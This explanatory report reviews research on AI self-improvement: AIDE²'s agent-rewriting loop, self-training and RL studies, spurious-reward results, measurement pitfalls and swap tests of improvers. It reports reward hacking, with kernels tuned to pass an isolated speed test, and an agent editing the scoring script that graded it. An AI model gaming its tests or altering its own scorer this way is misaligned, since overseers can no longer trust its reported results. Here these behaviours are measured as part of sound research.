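This arrangement penalises an agent that fits its programs too closely to the public data. In three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the outer loop rejected had beaten the current agent on the public score. Noise probably explains some of these cases, but the outer loop would have accepted many more rewrites if it had selected on the public score.

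The private score is held out from the research agent, but the outer loop uses it to choose between rewrites, so it is a selection score too. Srikanth and colleagues recognise this and test whether the improvements generalise using a third kind of score, from external benchmarks that had no influence on the run.

### Ninety-nine proposals and seven rewrites

The selection tasks covered machine learning, hard scheduling and optimisation puzzles like those in programming contests, and the design of harnesses for other agents. The starting agent was a simplified version of AIDE, an earlier research agent. Weco's commercial research agent, which people had developed over two years, wrote the new versions using Claude Opus 4.7. The research agents under test used Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model.

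In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the commercial agent's 0.749. The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of progress, since the loop would accept about four of 99 worthless rewrites on average. Two further complete runs accepted two and four rewrites.

One change in the final agent makes its grade harder to interpret. For one selection task, the private scoring script crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the agent's new code included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues describe the patch as a repair and note that the agent did not exploit the fault, but Chen and colleagues list it among cases where the test was compromised. Both descriptions can be right. The repair may have made the score more accurate, but the scoring is not held out from an agent that can change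 the scoring script, and some of the rise in the grade could come from the repair.

Most of the other changes concerned how the agent searches and what it remembers. The original agent always continued from its highest-scoring program. The final version (proposal 85) divides its effort among five general strategies, regularly tries a different strategy on the best program so far, and replaces the full history of earlier attempts with a short summary. Another change was meant to prevent the agent from choosing a program because of one lucky score, but when the researchers replayed the external runs, they found that it had never changed the agent's choice.

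### Four external benchmarks

Srikanth and colleagues tested the starting agent, version 47 (the best from the first half of the run), version 85 and the commercial agent under equal limits on each benchmark. The table gives average scores, each followed by one standard error.

| Agent | ALE-Bench: programming contests | MLE-Bench: Kaggle competitions | FML-Bench: machine-learning research, % | WeatherBench 2: weather forecasting |
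|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Version 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Version 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Commercial agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

Both new versions beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks. This is much stronger evidence than the rise in the grade, because none of these tasks influenced the choice of rewrites. ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench and FML-Bench contain new tasks from families in the selection set, so the researchers treat them as in-distribution.

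The weather task is less similar to the tasks used for optimisation. The agent had to improve the core of a physics-based forecasting program. The researchers scored the program's forecasts of four quantities, including temperature and wind, up to 15 days ahead. The score in the table measures improvement over the original program. Both new versions of the agent found the same family of changes in all three of their runs, while the starting agent and the commercial agent each found a comparable solution in at most one run.

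This is good evidence that the new versions can handle an unfamiliar subject. But it comes from only one task, which, like the selection tasks, involves improving code to raise a numerical score. It does not show whether the agent would be better at work without such a score, such as deciding which research question to pursue.

Some of the gain comes from spending the same money more efficiently. The shorter summaries cut the size of a typical prompt about 50-fold on ALE-Bench and 7-fold on MLE-Bench, which leaves money for more attempts. This is a real improvement for anyone with a fixed budget. On FML-Bench, however, every agent could take the same number of steps, so cheaper steps cannot explain the gain, although five of the starting agent's runs there ended early because its growing prompt no longer fitted in the model's context window.

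The new harness also worked with other models: GPT-5.4 on FML-Bench and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the weather task. In a separate comparison on ALE-Bench with a larger budget, version 85 using Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858, while the starting agent using Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, scored 1796. However, Fable 5 showed no clear gain from the new harness on MLE-Bench.

### Less reward hacking

The outer loop rewarded higher private scores, so it might also have produced agents that were better at exploiting tests. Srikanth and colleagues checked this with GPU kernel optimisation, which was not among the selection tasks. Each agent tried to make kernels faster in an isolated speed test. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train image and language models and measured how much of the speedup remained.

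A result counted as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but lost over half of that speedup in the training program, or crashed there. Across 38 combinations of kernel and training program, the reward hacking rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for both version 47 and the commercial agent, and 32% for version 85.

The fall from 55% to 32% is encouraging because the loop never measured this behaviour. However, this is a drop from 21 cases to 12, and the results are not fully independent because the same kernel can appear in more than one training program. Version 85's advantage over the commercial agent is only three cases. The rate would also fall if an agent simply found fewer speedups, because a kernel that shows no speedup in isolation cannot, by definition, count as reward hacking.

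The cause is also uncertain. Version 85 adds to every coding prompt a reminder that hidden data will determine the final score and that the solution should be robust. This reminder might account for much of the change, but the researchers did not test the rewrites separately.

### One run and a company baseline

All the externally tested versions come from one run, so the results do not show how often the loop would produce an agent this good. The two other complete runs also raised the grade, but Srikanth and colleagues did not test the final agents from those runs on the external benchmarks. They also tried using version 47 to do the rewriting, but the results were inconclusive.

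Version 85 had a higher average than version 47 on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench, and a lower one on MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2. Only the difference on ALE-Bench is large compared with the errors, so the later rewrites brought no clear benefit on the other three benchmarks, even though the selection grade kept rising after version 47.

Weco built both AIDE² and the commercial agent, so the comparison with human engineering also calls for caution. On FML-Bench, the commercial agent scored higher than six other agents, including the original AIDE, but the margins among the leaders were small, and Version 85 only matched the commercial agent. Version 85's clearest win was on ALE-Bench, where the commercial agent did no better than the simplified agent at the start of the run.

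## Do models trained on their own outputs learn anything new?

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² rewrite the code around a language model without changing its weights. Other self-improvement loops train the model on its own answers. Researchers disagree about whether this training lets the model solve problems it could not solve before, or only makes correct answers more frequent on problems it could already solve some of the time.

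### Training on filtered answers

STaR (2022) set the pattern for many of these loops. The model works through a set of problems, writing out its reasoning. A program checks the final answers against an answer key and discards the incorrect attempts. Finetuning on the remaining attempts makes similar reasoning more likely, and the updated model then attempts more problems. Because the program checks only the final answer, bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer also becomes training data.

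Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the wrong answers too. In a common version called GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem, and each answer earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to its *advantage*,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

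Some methods don't use the answer key and instead reward whichever answer the model gives most often. This works while the most common answer is usually right, but when it is wrong, training reinforces the mistake. Self-play methods such as Absolute Zero and R-Zero (2025) have the model write the problems as well. In Absolute Zero, the model writes small programs and questions about them, and running the programs gives the answers. In R-Zero, one copy of the model writes problems that another copy finds difficult, and the most common answer is again treated as correct.

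### Success within k attempts

Researchers usually tell the two effects apart with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large $k$, such as 256, pass@k roughly measures how many problems the model can solve at all.

Suppose a model faces ten problems. Each attempt has a 40% chance of success on five of them and a 3% chance on the other five. Training raises the 40% chance to 90%. The table shows what happens if the chance on the harder problems stays at 3% and if it falls to zero.

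| | Pass@1, % | Pass@8, % | Pass@256, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.5 | 60 | 100 |
| Trained, harder problems still at 3% | 46.5 | 61 | 100 |
| Trained, harder problems at zero | 45 | 50 | 50 |

Accuracy more than doubles in both cases. In the first case the model can still solve the same ten problems as before, but in the second it can solve only five of them. Someone who tested only single attempts would hardly notice the difference.

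The problems a model can solve are not sharply separated from those it cannot. A model that fails 128 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 2.3% (at 95% confidence), so "unsolved" means unsolved within a stated number of attempts. A rise in pass@1 is also useful in itself, since most users want one good answer. But a training loop that only makes existing successes more frequent will run out of things to improve.

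### The evidence for sharpening

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the success rate on the training problems with one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

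The trained model may have fallen behind the original because its answers were less varied. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the randomness of its answers to match the original's. This helped a little, but the trained model still did worse. They also compared reinforcement learning with *distillation*, in which a model trains on the worked answers of a stronger one. The distilled model did better than the original at every number of attempts.

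Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) interpret the crossing curves differently. They argue that training promotes correct reasoning and reduces lucky guesses, so some of the original model's successes at large $k$ may be right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read the reasoning for some of the hardest problems. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 school maths problems they checked. That sample is small, but the same crossing appeared in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

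Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, found the same pattern in a STaR loop. The model saw two examples of a text transformation, such as rewriting a name or date, and had to write a short program that would also work on further examples. Strozzi created the tasks by running randomly generated programs, so the correct outputs were known exactly and no stronger model was involved. After two rounds, the trained model solved 53.0% of the easier tasks within 8 attempts, compared with 46.0% for the starting model. Within 64 attempts, the trained model solved 61.5% and the starting model solved 68.0%. The starting model also solved more tasks within 64 attempts on harder tasks, and in all four repetitions of the training.

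Evidence from individual problems supports the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) isolated 29 school maths problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right after it. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But a longer run of 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under lenient marking, which the paper counts as a modest gain in reasoning on top of better formatting.

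### When training reaches new problems

The formula for the advantage explains much of this. If every answer in a group is wrong, every reward equals the average and the advantages are all zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A problem with a 1% success rate produces at least one correct answer in about 15% of groups of 16. With a 0.01% success rate, this happens in about one group in 600. Ordinary training therefore updates the model mostly on problems it can already solve fairly often.

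Longer training gives rare successes more chances to occur. ProRL (2025), which trained a model on varied tasks for much longer than usual, makes the best-known claim that this works. According to Strozzi, the trained model had a higher pass@k at every $k$ and solved some problems that the original model had never solved.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give a more controlled demonstration. They invented a programming language based on an old puzzle game, so the model could not have seen solutions in it. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model never succeeded in 128 attempts. Training that rewarded only complete solutions produced no progress. The researchers then tried starting with about 100 steps in which the reward was the share of test cases passed, before switching to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps the model still solved fewer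 than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose abruptly, and it eventually solved every puzzle in a separate test set of 100.

That is hard to describe as sharpening. But the method doesn't always work, and on a harder family of puzzles, partial credit never led to a complete solution. A second experiment, on programs that simulate bouncing balls, tested how far such learning generalises. After training on basic cases, the model solved 50 to 75% of slightly harder ones but few of the hardest. It solved 60 to 70% of cases that combined skills it had practised separately, but almost none of those that required a different kind of solution.

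A stronger model can also supply the missing first success. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used 256 attempts per problem to find problems at the edge of a model's ability. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 such problems and then returned to reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The improvement was not purely self-generated, although the model received little outside help.

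So both sides of the dispute can be right about their own experiments. Right-or-wrong rewards mostly strengthen what the model can already do. Training takes the model beyond those abilities when something else, such as partial credit or a few worked solutions, leads it to its first success.

### Gains from random rewards

Some gains do not require a meaningful reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, which contains 500 competition problems. Correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 points, rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from the wrong-label and random rewards, or got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data cutoff, no reward except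 the correct one raised Qwen's score by more than 4.5 points.

A low starting score may have exaggerated these gains. According to *Spurious Rewards*, Graphcore's summary of the paper, critics put the untrained model's accuracy at 64.3%, compared with the paper's 49.4%. Measured from the higher figure, random rewards would add about 6.5 points and correct rewards about 14. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model given a few examples in its prompt, which requires no further training.

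Even a smaller gain needs explaining, because rewards assigned by coin toss push an answer's probability down as often as up. Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a word's probability. With a limit of 20%, a word at 50% can rise only to 60%. For a word at 85%, the limit would be 102%, which it can never reach. Over many updates, this could favour whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen's reasoning often includes Python code, which it doesn't run, and its answers are more accurate when it writes code. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training.

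Another possible explanation is *contamination*, meaning the model saw the test questions during pretraining. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama. On a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards steadily improved performance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo.

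Contamination probably explains much of the effect on MATH-500, but it can't explain all the results. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and calculate that the bias from GRPO's limit is too small to produce them. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, saw gains on newly generated problems. They trained two versions of an OLMo model on identical answers with identical random rewards. One version came from the end of the model's main pretraining and the other from shortly afterwards, when its training data had become more focused on particular tasks. When the answers were written by the later version, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7.

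The averages matter here because Mao and colleagues also highlight the best runs. When trained on answers written by the earlier version, the later version went from 13.5% to 80.0% in the best of 16 runs, but its average gain was only 4.5 points. The best run's gain is too large to be measurement noise. However, identifying that run requires marking the results against correct answers, so training at random and keeping the best model is still a search guided by those answers.

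*Checking the Checkers* (2026) concludes that the cause is still open, because the studies used different prompts, settings and models. Even so, a higher score on an old benchmark after self-training does not show that the model learned anything from the reward. A second run with random rewards would show how much of the gain occurs without that reward.

### The unchanged model in *Phantom Gains*

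In *Phantom Gains*, published in August 2026, Xu and colleagues used an even simpler control. They took every measurement on an untrained copy of the model as well as on the trained ones. The untrained copy seemed to have learned 6 maths problems and lost 9, although it had not changed.

False gains also appeared in a common statistic that counts a problem as newly solvable if the original model failed all 128 attempts and the trained one succeeded at least once. By this measure, the untrained copy had become able to solve 7 of 25 competition problems, each through a single lucky success. Requiring two successes removed those seven cases, but the stricter rule still produced false gains at an average rate of 5.8% when the researchers evaluated the untrained model eleven times and compared all 110 ordered pairs of evaluations.

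They replaced the rule with a statistical test for each problem. The test compares the trained model's successes with all 1,408 attempts by the untrained model and corrects for the number of problems tested. They also applied it to each evaluation of the untrained model in turn, treating that evaluation as if it came after training, and found no gains.

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds of 256 problems each and tested it on 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026. The last column of the table covers the 22 problems that the original model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

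| Training | Runs | Change in accuracy, points | Rarely solved problems improved, of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 1 | +1.8 | 2 |
| Finetuning on majority-vote answers | 3 | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Reinforcement learning with majority vote | 1 | +1.6 | 1 |
| Distillation from a stronger model | 3 | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |
| None | – | – | 0 |

Distillation improved results on rarely solved problems, which shows that the test could detect such improvement, but self-training produced very little. Distillation's larger overall gain does not explain the difference, because its advantage on these problems was greater than a uniform improvement would predict. On the ten problems that the original model never solved, distillation improved five across its three runs and the self-training methods together improved two. This difference is not significant, so the experiment provides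 little evidence about problems wholly beyond the original model.

Xu and colleagues describe seven measurement errors, each of which would have led them to a wrong or unsupported conclusion.

| Error | Conclusion it would have supported |
|---|---|
| One answer per problem | An untrained model loses 1.5 problems for each one it learns |
| One success counts as a new ability | Majority voting opens up 14% of the unsolved AIME problems |
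| A fixed limit on answer length | Distillation does the most damage |
| Too few test problems | Two training methods do not differ |
| One training run | Majority voting does less damage than STaR |
| A safety test of ten prompts | Self-training makes refusals of harmful requests 10 points rarer |
| One run of the control | Requiring two successes removes every false gain |

The answer-length result arose because the distilled model had picked up its teacher's wordy style. The share of its answers that hit the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%, and unfinished answers were marked wrong. The comparison between majority voting and STaR reversed when the researchers repeated the training. In the first run, majority voting lost 0.55 problems for each one gained, and STaR lost 0.70. In the next two runs, majority voting lost 1.53 and 1.33, while STaR lost 0.74 and 0.45.

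The paper recommends seven practices:

1. Run an untrained control for every statistic, and report its margin of error.
2. Give the control the same design as the trained runs, including the number of evaluations.
3. Judge whether a model can solve a problem by its success rate over many attempts.
4. Test each problem against a pooled baseline instead of counting successes above a threshold.
5. Record the length of answers at every stage.
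6. Calculate beforehand how many problems the comparison needs.
7. Repeat the training at least three times and score every run on the same problems.

Five of these evaluations need no new experiments if a study already compares several methods, because each method's starting point is another evaluation of the untrained model. In this study, four evaluations were too few for a stable baseline, but nine were enough.

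The conclusion about self-training in *Phantom Gains* applies to a narrow set of conditions. The training lasted about 270 steps, adjusted only a small set of added weights, and used one family of models. ProRL and the puzzle experiments used longer training or richer rewards, so *Phantom Gains* does not contradict them.

### What the model forgets

A rise in average accuracy can also hide losses on individual problems. Xu and colleagues tested for such losses on 1,163 maths problems of middling difficulty for the model. In the STaR run, average accuracy rose by 5.6 points, but the model could no longer reliably solve 106 problems that it had solved before. After finetuning on majority-vote answers, the model lost 88 problems, while the untrained control typically lost 8. More than half of the losses were larger than any change in success rate that the untrained model showed between evaluations.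 The researchers chose problems near the limit of the model's ability, where losses are easiest to see, so the rate of loss on ordinary tasks would probably be lower.

Reinforcement learning with a majority vote did worse damage. In all three runs aimed at the AIME problems, the model eventually repeated itself endlessly. This failure was not visible in the loop's own signal. In one run, the accuracy of the majority vote on the training problems rose from 77.9% to 85.1%, while the share of test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47% to 96%.

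A model that keeps training on new material can forget more and more of what it learned earlier. When SEAL, a 2025 system that writes its own training data, trained on a series of text passages, its accuracy on questions about earlier passages tended to decline as it trained on later ones. A loop that tests each update only on the newest material would accept all of these updates.

Developers would detect the decline if they repeated earlier tests after every round, as the G0 level of *SelfImprove-Bench* does for agents. Repairing it is harder in a model's weights than in a harness, because developers can delete one bad rule from a prompt and keep the rest, but if they restore earlier weights, they also lose everything useful the model has learned since.

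## What would show that a system has become better at improving itself?

A system that has improved is not necessarily better at making further improvements. After twenty rounds, the expense agent has better instructions for handling claims, but it may be no better at working out why it fails and what to change. The improver, the part of a system that proposes changes, does that work. A loop can produce a much better agent even if its improver never changes. People who claim "recursive self-improvement" usually mean that the improver gets better too, so progress now makes later progress easier.

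### Why a single run cannot tell

Suppose the company also lets its agent rewrite the procedure it uses to analyse failures. The original procedure adds 3 points in an early round, and a rewritten one adds 1 point in a later round. The new procedure may be worse, or it may be better but have only difficult errors left to fix. Larger gains would be just as ambiguous, because an unchanged procedure can add more points once the agent becomes easier to improve.

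Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two systems, A and B, which both score zero. Any improver raises the score by an average of 0.1 if it starts from A and 0.8 if it starts from B. If the earlier improver works on A and the later one on B, the later one will appear eight times as good, although the two improvers are equally good.

Systems with the same score can easily differ this much. One expense agent might score zero because it cannot do the arithmetic, and another because it writes "212 euros" where the marking script requires "212", which a single edit would fix.

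The table compares this explanation with the opposite one, in which only the improver matters.

| System | Improver | Tried in the run? | Gain if only the system matters | Gain if only the improver matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Earlier | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A | Later | No | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B | Earlier | No | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | Later | Yes | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Both explanations predict the same gains for the two combinations in the run. They differ only on the combinations that nobody tried.

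More generally, let $g(s,I)$ be the average true gain when improver $I$ works on system $s$ with a fixed budget. A run provides evidence about $g(s_0,I_0)$, then $g(s_1,I_1)$, and so on. Whether the later improver is better for system $s_1$ depends on

$$g(s_1,I_1)-g(s_1,I_0),$$

but the run never tries $I_0$ on $s_1$. Chen and colleagues prove that if the state of the system completely determines its improver, no number of such runs can reveal this difference. Real loops may not be quite so rigid, since random changes can produce two different improvers for the same system. But a loop that changes its improver only through its own accepted edits comes close to the case in the proof.

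### The swap test

Researchers can try the missing combinations in a *swap test*. They make two copies of one system, then let the earlier improver work on one copy and the later improver work on the other, with the same budget. They then score both on held-out tasks. Everything except the improver, including any saved notes, must be identical in the two copies, and equal starting scores are not enough.

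The result applies only to that starting system, so a broader claim requires testing several. Each improver also needs more than one run, because either could do well once by luck. To show that improvement is compounding, researchers would have to repeat the swap test over several generations and find that the newer improvers' advantage grows.

Many papers instead run the whole loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with the original improver frozen. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper, for example, compares its system with a search in which the original agent makes all the changes. This comparison can show that letting the improver change helped over the run, but not that the final improver is better than the first. An early edit in the first run might have led to a system that was easy to improve, and the original improver might have done equally well starting from that system.

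Of the 90 studies in Chen and colleagues' review that call their own systems recursively self-improving, 26 claim to have produced a better improver. Of these, 23 report some related comparison, and in 22 the proposed system did better than the alternative. Only 4 of the 26 ran a swap test with a matched budget. Another 3 used the same starting system but did not state that the budgets were equal, 7 compared an evolving improver with a frozen one, and 9 made some other comparison, such as freezing the judge. The remaining 3 reported no related comparison.

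These counts are more reliable than most in the review because an independent coder who had not seen the original classifications assessed every improver comparison. The coder's classification of the type of comparison matched the original for 81% of the works.

The later improver did better in the MetaRSI, Sivia and MASS swap tests, while the fourth test, STOP, had mixed results. Sivia compared its initial and learned procedures for revising the same skill, and MASS compared two generations of a model as designers of workflows for the same tasks.

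### STOP: the answer depends on the model

In STOP, the improver is a short program. It takes a piece of code and a scoring function, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also code, it can work on itself. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, scored each improver $I$ by the average quality of the solutions it produced:

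$$\hat u(I)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D}u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

Each task in the set $D$ has a scoring function $u$ and a starting solution $s$. The weights of the language model $L$ stay the same throughout.

The main task used strings of ten bits, each labelled according to whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones, but some labels were wrong. A solution is a program that learns from labelled strings and predicts the labels of new ones. To compare improvers from successive rounds, the researchers gave each improver the same starting solution and scored the solutions they produced on 50 new instances of the task.

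The average score over five runs rose during the first three rounds with GPT-4, but it fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. A loop that rewrites its improver can therefore make the improver worse, and a result for one model may not hold for another.

The researchers then took one of the better GPT-4 improvers, produced by four rounds of self-improvement, and tried it on five other problems without changing it further. The table gives the solutions' scores as percentages.

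| Problem | Starting solution | Original improver | Later improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between strings on a grid | 43.9 | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4 | 20.6 | 22.1 |
| Satisfying logical formulas (3-SAT) | 0 | 21.2 | 75.1 |
| Dividing a network (max-cut) | 0 | 58.7 | 74.2 |
| The bit puzzle without wrong labels | 50.0 | 59.3 | 81.7 |

The later improver did better on all five, so it had gained something useful beyond the original puzzle. But the researchers had picked it for its good results, so the table does not show how well a typical improver from the loop would transfer. All the tests also involved small programs, and Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver can get better at such tasks without getting better at rewriting itself.

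### MetaRSI: a larger gain from the same system

MetaRSI can change much more. It generates training data, edits a harness and retrains the weights of a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. A scheduler chooses which of these to do next and can revise the procedures for proposing changes. After each cycle of improvement, called a term, another agent revises the scheduler's instructions.

For the swap test, the developers took the system released after the first term and improved it once with the original improver and once with the revised one. *MetaRSI / RSI2* reports that the original improver raised the system's average score on four benchmarks by 4.9 points, while the revised improver raised it by 7.2. The revised improver's advantage ranged from 1.6 points on Terminal-Bench to 3.3 on competition maths. Both improvers had the same budget, and neither could see the data used in the final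 tests. The scores are averages over five runs.

This test is good evidence that the revised improver is better, at least for one system and these benchmarks. But the revised improver had already worked on the same kinds of tasks, so it may have learned to raise these scores in particular. The equal budgets also leave out the cost of revising the improver, which the developers counted separately, so the test doesn't show that revising it was the best use of the money.

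The developers continued both branches for a total of five terms. The branch with continued revisions gained 26.2 points overall, and the other gained 20.7. From the third term on, however, the branches contained different systems, so this longer comparison is between an evolving improver and a frozen one.

The gain per term shrank in both branches, from 7.2 points in the second term to 1.4 in the fifth with revisions, and from 4.9 to 0.7 without them. But the improver could still have been getting better while the remaining problems got harder. A new swap test in each term could have separated the two effects.

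### Hyperagents: from reviewing papers to grading proofs

In a hyperagent, a *meta agent* rewrites both itself and the *task agent*. In one experiment, hyperagents learned to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers and to write reward functions for training a simulated robot. On held-out papers, the median accuracy over five runs was 0.710 when the meta agent could rewrite itself and 0.0 when it could not.

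The developers then tested whether what the meta agents had learned would help in a new subject, the grading of solutions to olympiad maths problems. Each meta agent was now frozen and had 50 iterations to produce a better task agent. The original meta agent made no progress in the median run, while those from the earlier runs reached an accuracy of 0.630. But the developers had moved each task agent along with its meta agent, so the two arms started from different systems. Chen and colleagues therefore did not count the experiment as a swap test.

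A November 2026 revision of *Hyperagents* fills this gap by moving each part separately. The table gives the median gain in grading accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Original task agent | Transferred task agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original meta agent | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) | 0.100 (0.0 to 0.560) |
| Transferred meta agent | 0.620 (0.550 to 0.660) | 0.630 (0.540 to 0.630) |

The left-hand column is very close to a strict swap test, because only the meta agent differs. It shows that almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent. The transferred meta agents had acquired general tools that could plausibly help with any subject, such as a record of which changes had worked and a memory of earlier conclusions.

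The budgets allow the same number of iterations, but a meta agent that does more work in each one could still use more computation. A larger concern is that the original task agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format. Much of the gain may come from fixing this, as with system B in the two-state example. The original meta agent had the same chance to fix the format and usually failed, so the difference between the two meta agents is real. But it is weak evidence of which would be better at improving an agent that already worked.

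A further experiment started with ProofAutoGrader, a grading system written by people. Over 200 iterations, a transferred meta agent raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601. The baseline is the unmodified ProofAutoGrader, so the result does not show whether the original meta agent could have improved it as much.

The advantage of a transferred meta agent also nearly disappeared in longer runs that started from simple agents and let the meta agents keep changing. After 200 iterations, runs with transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and runs from the original hyperagent reached 0.610, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier experience gave the system a head start, but there is no clear evidence that the improvements compounded.

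### AIDE²'s ignition test

AIDE²'s developers ran a similar experiment, which they called the *ignition test*. They tested whether version 47, the best agent from the first half of the original run, was better at writing new versions than Weco's commercial agent, which had written them in that run.

Version 47 and the commercial agent each completed three runs of 50 steps, starting with version 47 as the agent to be improved. The final grades averaged 0.780 when version 47 did the rewriting and 0.782 when the commercial agent did. Version 47 seemed to reach its final level sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs each too few to draw conclusions about speed or final quality.

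The grades are also the scores used for selection. Both arms had the same number of steps, so the winner's curse probably inflated their grades by similar amounts, but one arm could have fitted the selection tasks more closely than the other. Testing the final agents on external benchmarks would have checked this, but Srikanth and colleagues say that the cost of doing so, and of running more repetitions, was prohibitive. The test already took 300 steps, about three times as many as the original run.

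The test was harder to pass because it compared version 47 with a commercial agent that people had developed over two years. A comparison with the simplified agent that began the original run would have shown whether the loop had produced a better improver than the one it started with. This remains possible even if version 47 is no better than the commercial agent.

### Evidence from an AI company

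In the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Hao Wu, Fan Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude that some systems have improved how they produce updates in limited settings, but that existing studies do not establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates. The experiments are small compared with the work of an AI company, where the improver consists of researchers and their AI tools and computers. If a company's models start to improve faster, the cause may be better AI tools, extra staff or more computing power.

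Surveying a developer's staff does not establish whether a system has become better at improving itself. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. That section relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models, which METR found provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted that in its own earlier research it had struggled to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys.

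Even a clear rise in the pace of research would not show that progress will keep accelerating. If AI tools double the speed of research once and then stop getting better, progress continues at the new speed. For the pace to keep rising, each new generation of models has to speed up research again, by enough to make up for any increase in the difficulty of the problems.

A company could get closer to a swap test by giving similar research teams the same training code and computing power, but AI assistants from different generations. It could then compare the models the teams produced. This would be expensive, and it would need several teams for each generation of assistant, because differences between researchers would also affect the results.

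### Can models do the research themselves?

RSI Bench, which the company Scale AI released in December 2026, tests whether models can do parts of AI research without people. It has 45 tasks in ten areas, from choosing training data to making models run faster. According to *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026), an agent starts each task with a working baseline and can use at most 12 hours of computation on an H100, a powerful graphics processor. It can check its work on validation data as often as it likes, but the final score comes from a hidden test.

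The score is the share of the headroom, the gap between the baseline and the best theoretically possible result, that a method closes. A method that does worse than the baseline gets a negative score. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of 13 models, closed 29.7% of the headroom on average over three attempts at every task, and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. On pre-training tasks, which concern the first and largest stage of training a language model, no model averaged more than 6.2%.

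These percentages do not compare models with human researchers. The best possible result may be out of anyone's reach, so a score of 29.7% does not mean the model does 30% of a researcher's job. The low scores on pre-training are also hard to apply to a large company, because pre-training there takes far more computation than the benchmark allows.

The design is similar to a swap test. Each model starts from the same baseline with the same limits on time and hardware, and a hidden test scores the result. GPT-6 Astra scored 24.9%, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about a month later, scored higher, so it appears to be better at this kind of research. The benchmark does not capture recursion, because it does not measure how much GPT-6 Astra contributed to building its successor, and an entirely human team could have produced the same rise.

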